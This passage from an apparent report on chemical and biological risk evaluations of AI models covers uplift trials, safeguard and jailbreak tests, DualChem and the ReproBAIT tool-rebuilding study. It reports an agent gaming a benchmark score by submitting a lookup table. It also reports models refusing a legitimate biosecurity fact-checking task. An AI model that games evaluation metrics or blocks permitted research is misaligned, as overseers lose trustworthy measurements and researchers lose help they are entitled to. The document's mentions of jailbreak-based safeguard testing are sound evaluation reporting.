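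There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of the AI group managed to grow cells, against 63 per cent of the others. The researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

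The trial does not support the institute's statement about heavier use. Within the AI group, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. However, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real connection, and the researchers tested for one only on that task. Forty per cent of participants never uploaded an image, so they did not use the image-based help at which the institute had just found that models outperformed the experts. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

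The result surprised specialists. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted on average that 12 per cent would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. A co-author of the trial, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), concluded that the risk from current models was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. The author also warned that trials may underestimate the risk, since many participants are slow to learn how to use AI well and outside developers need months to build better tools around a new model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

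### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The next generation of models could make a large difference if novices failed because the models misled them, but might not help much if novices failed because they lacked practical skill. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the policy institute RAND published a reanalysis of the trial, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), which examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. It supports the first explanation, at least for assembling DNA.

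Before any practical work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group requested the right pieces but only 12 of them (21 per cent) made the correct plasmids, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Others chose the right pieces but the wrong method. By their last attempts, only 29 people were using a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues present this as an upper bound on the success rate at the practical step, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory.

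Choosing the pieces is done on a computer, where one might expect an AI model to be most useful. The UK institute's finding that models could not reliably put a plasmid together points to the same weakness. The reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. This is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but only another trial can measure it. Most of the AI group's 29 well-prepared participants still failed.

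Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments exaggerate the importance of hands-on knowledge and that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated person in making a biological weapon. Their evidence included conversations in which three models gave accurate instructions for recovering a virus, and the case of a terrorist who had taught himself complicated chemistry. The Active Site trial is evidence against the idea that good instructions are enough for an ordinary novice. But it lasted only eight weeks, so it can't rule out that they are enough for an exceptional novice, who might work for years. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI also worried most about a persistent, resourceful novice, though they found that its errors could set back even someone with some experience by months.

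### Comparing the institute with the companies

The trial included Claude Opus 4, and the result is some evidence that the model did not greatly help the average novice in a laboratory. It doesn't show that Anthropic's precaution was unnecessary. To go without it, Anthropic needed to rule out significant help, and the trial's estimate ranges from a slightly lower success rate to one more than doubled.

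The Trends Report is harder to compare with the company ratings because it names no models and includes no judgement on whether any had crossed a company threshold. The institute says it assesses models against the companies' own thresholds, but it published none of those assessments, so readers cannot tell whether it considered ChatGPT agent's High rating premature, correct or overdue.

UK AISI also withheld the names of the systems whose safeguards it tested. It compared two systems released six months apart and found a universal attack on the biological safeguards of each. The attack on the first took an expert ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness, and the attack on the second took more than seven hours. This is good evidence that at least one company's protections had improved a great deal. But simple attacks still worked on some other recent systems, and without names the public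 could not tell which.

Readers also can't tell from the report what o1 contributed, especially because the institute had withheld its own results on that model. Models outperformed the experts on biology questions in early 2024 and on troubleshooting in the middle of that year, before OpenAI had released even o1-preview. The first feasible protocols came later, but they could have come from Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six weeks before o1, rather than from o1 itself.

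## 2026: American safeguard tests, a halt in publication and new methods

The UK institute's Trends Report named no models. The US centre named the models it tested, and after its renaming in 2025 it published assessments of leading Chinese ones, including DeepSeek's in September 2025 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The centre had tested whether o1 could answer practical laboratory questions correctly, but its published biology test of GLM-5.2 checked whether the model would answer sensitive questions at all.

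### The safeguards of GLM-5.2

On 16 June 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

The centre tested GLM-5.2, other Chinese models and several models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a private set of sensitive biology questions. AI graders judged whether each answer fully complied with the request. The centre also measured how detailed each answer was by counting how many of the keywords relevant to the question it contained. GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models, but it complied much more often than the American models and gave more detailed answers than they did.

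GLM-5.2 still complied more often than the American models when the centre added publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. But the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, which is a good reason to measure detail as well as compliance.

The centre acknowledged that its benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". In the orange juice example, an answer that mentioned iodine, starch and a change of colour would score well for detail even if it told the student to stop at the wrong colour. The test also doesn't measure uplift, because it involved no human users and no comparison with the internet.

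Some of the gap between the American and Chinese models may come from separate filters rather than from how the companies trained their models. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any such filters the companies had added. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without filters, because anyone who downloads a model can do the same. The comparison is still fair for a malicious user choosing between the two, though it probably makes the Chinese models look safer than they are. People can remove the refusals from a downloaded model altogether, so CAISI treated its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

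A company can also change the safeguards on a model it hosts. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, which the group now runs regularly on models from ten developers. Most scores changed little between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts to about 57 per cent.

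Strong safeguards can also block legitimate research. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, tried to use AI agents to check the facts in a review of biosecurity testing. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), he reported that nearly every model refused and that he finished the job by hand. The centre's test used only sensitive questions, so it could not measure how often the American models refused to help researchers like him.

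### Capability results after o1

The GLM-5.2 report also compares the overall capabilities of 35 models, using 15 benchmarks of software, cybersecurity, mathematics, and science and general knowledge. None of these is devoted to biology or chemistry. Two of the science tests include both subjects along with physics:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
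| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple choice) | 91.4% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad problems) | 74.5% | 73.5% | 83.0% |

The centre gave no separate scores for biology or chemistry. The differences on GPQA are within the margin of error, so the Chinese models seem about as good at textbook science as the American one. This is concerning because their safeguards are weaker. These results are much less informative than the o1 report, which had scores for troubleshooting protocols and planning DNA work.

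The centre ran the American models with their separate filters switched off for these capability tests, so it had the access needed to test their knowledge of dangerous biology. The report doesn't say whether it tested this.

### The halt in publication

The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its AI safety reports, according to ABC News. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

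The centre was in a weak position. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. In April a new director lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then took over as acting director. The centre's new name, CAISSI, replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could politicise the centre's decisions, or that the centre might soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

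Both could be true, since an office can gain influence and lose independence at the same time. The loss of independence would be particularly serious for biological and chemical tests, because outsiders can't repeat a test with secret questions and would probably not notice if someone softened the result. But the new reporting line does not obviously explain the halt. Congress was asking about the missing reports in August, and in November the former officials described the White House's request as recent.

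The Trump administration also declined to release key documents about its voluntary framework for testing AI models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration had reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for information.

NIST has continued to publish guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) ("SI" is short for super intelligence) announced a report on how organisations should handle failures and misuse of AI. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Both came from NIST's cybersecurity programme, and neither contains test results for a named model. Since the halt, the centre itself has only contributed to a chemistry benchmark and produced a draft guide to measuring uplift.

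### DualChem

The joint test of o1 left out chemistry, and the companies mostly tested biology. DualChem, which the data company Scale AI published on 28 October 2026, partly fills that gap. It came out of a February 2025 research agreement between Scale AI and the centre. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose the subject, and that experts from the centre and other agencies advised on the scope and question types (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

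The benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemists wrote questions that either an honest researcher or someone planning harm could ask, and evaluators with PhD-level expertise reviewed them. Scale keeps the questions private so that companies can't train their models on them.

Sehwag (2026) reports in *Introducing DualChem* that more than 30 leading models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32 per cent without a model and 48 per cent with one.

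This is one of the few published uplift results for chemistry, and the participants, chemistry graduates, have the kind of basic technical training that OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds describe. The gain of 16 percentage points made success one and a half times as likely and roughly doubled the odds. If AI had multiplied the odds by 4.7, as it did in the UK institute's study of written virology protocols, the graduates would have scored about 69 per cent.

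The graduates with AI did about as well as an average model working alone, and much worse than the best one. They may have used a weaker model or overruled correct answers. If the graduates and the models answered comparable questions, graduates who copied the best model would have scored about 67 per cent, so the measured uplift could rise even if the models did not improve.

Sehwag's announcement omits the number of participants and whether those without a model could search the internet. If they could not, a search engine might also have produced some of the 16-point gain. Participants also answered questions rather than doing any chemistry.

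DualChem measured judgement as well as knowledge. Models often identified a possible harmful use for a question but answered it anyway. This is not necessarily a fault, since most people who ask how to purify a compound have a legitimate reason. More worryingly, refusals had little to do with the balance of risk and benefit. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this pattern. The models' ratings of each question's danger also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

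Scale sells testing services to governments and companies, and its executive told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar benchmarks in other fields. Scale therefore has an interest in showing that such tests are needed. Keeping the questions secret is sensible, but it makes them harder for anyone else to check.

### A draft guide to measuring uplift

On 24 November 2026, the centre asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST SP 2400-801, by 22 February 2027. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft. The centre had drafted a similar guide for automated benchmarks early in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

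The new draft addresses a gap that the centre acknowledged in its o1 report, where it called for human uplift studies in the laboratory. The draft offers methods for measuring uplift but does not measure it for any model, so it cannot show how much o1 or its successors help a beginner.

Agreed methods would still be useful, because the existing results are hard to compare. The UK institute published an odds ratio without success rates, and Scale published success rates without the number of participants. If every study published both success rates and the number of participants, as Active Site did, readers could convert one study's result into the terms of another's.

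### Can coding agents rebuild biological tools?

The UK institute went on publishing, and in October 2026 it reported results for named models. Its new test concerned biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins. Some developers keep the code for these tools private to protect their business or prevent misuse. Keeping the code private offers less protection if a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs by itself) can rebuild the tool from the paper describing it.

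Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, a joint project of the institute and SecureBio, tested four agents on three tools. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the training data, and either the paper's abstract or its full text. It had no internet access. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's score on one chosen measure. These are the averages over three attempts with the full paper:

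| Tool | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed closed-source tool (designs molecules) | 100.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| ProteinMPNN (finds a sequence to fit a protein's shape) | 109.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| RFdiffusion3 (generates new protein shapes) | 22.8% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 18.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.6 per cent on the hardest tool, RFdiffusion3, by submitting a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a tool that could generate new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60 per cent on its best attempt, but almost all of its proteins lacked a common structural feature that the real tool's proteins nearly always have. The researchers concluded that no agent had clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3.

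Twelve hours may have been too short. When the researchers ran the original RFdiffusion3 training code for the same time on the same type of processor, it scored zero. The original ProteinMPNN code reached 89 per cent, and three of the four agents averaged more than that. Claude scored more than 100 per cent, but this doesn't mean that it built a better tool, because the agents, unlike the original developers, were working towards one measure.

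Rebuilding the tools was cheap, with an average attempt costing about $13 for the molecule designer, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3. The full paper helped only a little, raising the average for ProteinMPNN from 84.5 to 92.2 per cent, so publishing just an abstract would have given a developer little protection in this test.

Some agents may have remembered the published code from their training. An AI judge found clear or suggestive signs of this in 24 of the 72 attempts, 17 of them on ProteinMPNN. Only three of the 24 attempts on the closed-source tool showed such signs, so they are better evidence about tools whose code is secret. But that tool was also the easiest of the three, and the score measured only whether the molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would do anything useful.

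The agents were also given the training data, which somebody copying a private tool would have to find or collect. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest controlling access to data as one way to reduce misuse. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), published the same day, tested leaving selected data out of a protein model's training. This weakened the targeted abilities without much harm to its other abilities, but the protection did not necessarily survive further training by a user.

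ReproBAIT measures what an agent can do alone, so it does not measure uplift, but it does bring together two risks that biosecurity researchers used to treat separately. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that the field expected language models to "raise the floor" by helping novices and biological tools to "raise the ceiling" by helping experts. An agent that can build or modify biological tools could do some of both, although its user would still need to know what to do with the result.

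### Company assessments turn to experts

Anthropic now treats several Claude models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It took this step with Opus 4 in 2025 as a precaution. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore focused on a higher threshold, CB-2, which a model meets if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop and use a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not do this.

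Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but they objected to how much the decision rested on a few people's judgement. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main exercises, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Some of this reliance is hard to avoid, because few people are qualified to judge whether a model can replace a leading weapons scientist. But with so few experts, replacing one or two might have changed the result.

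The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which involved modelling and designing RNA sequences, had understated the model's ability. Human participants had up to two or three hours, while the model had a two-hour budget for using tools and could process a million tokens (pieces of text), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Since models often do better on hard tasks when they can work for longer, Anthropic could answer this objection by publishing scores at several budgets.

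OpenAI has also added tests of research ability, and Turner (2026) quotes its descriptions of three exploratory ones in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In the first, the model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis. This test uses only 21 experimental results from seven academics, so a few lucky predictions could noticeably change the score. In the second, the model develops new methods for computational biology, and in the third it carries out laboratory work in a simulation using harmless organisms. All three are closer to a professional scientist's work than to a beginner's school-level titration.

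Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological abilities, though it gave outside assessors a near-final version to examine some other risks, such as the model acting autonomously. A government may still have tested those abilities. The UK institute continues to share its chemical and biological findings directly with leading companies and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). A company can therefore receive a result that never appears in its system card.
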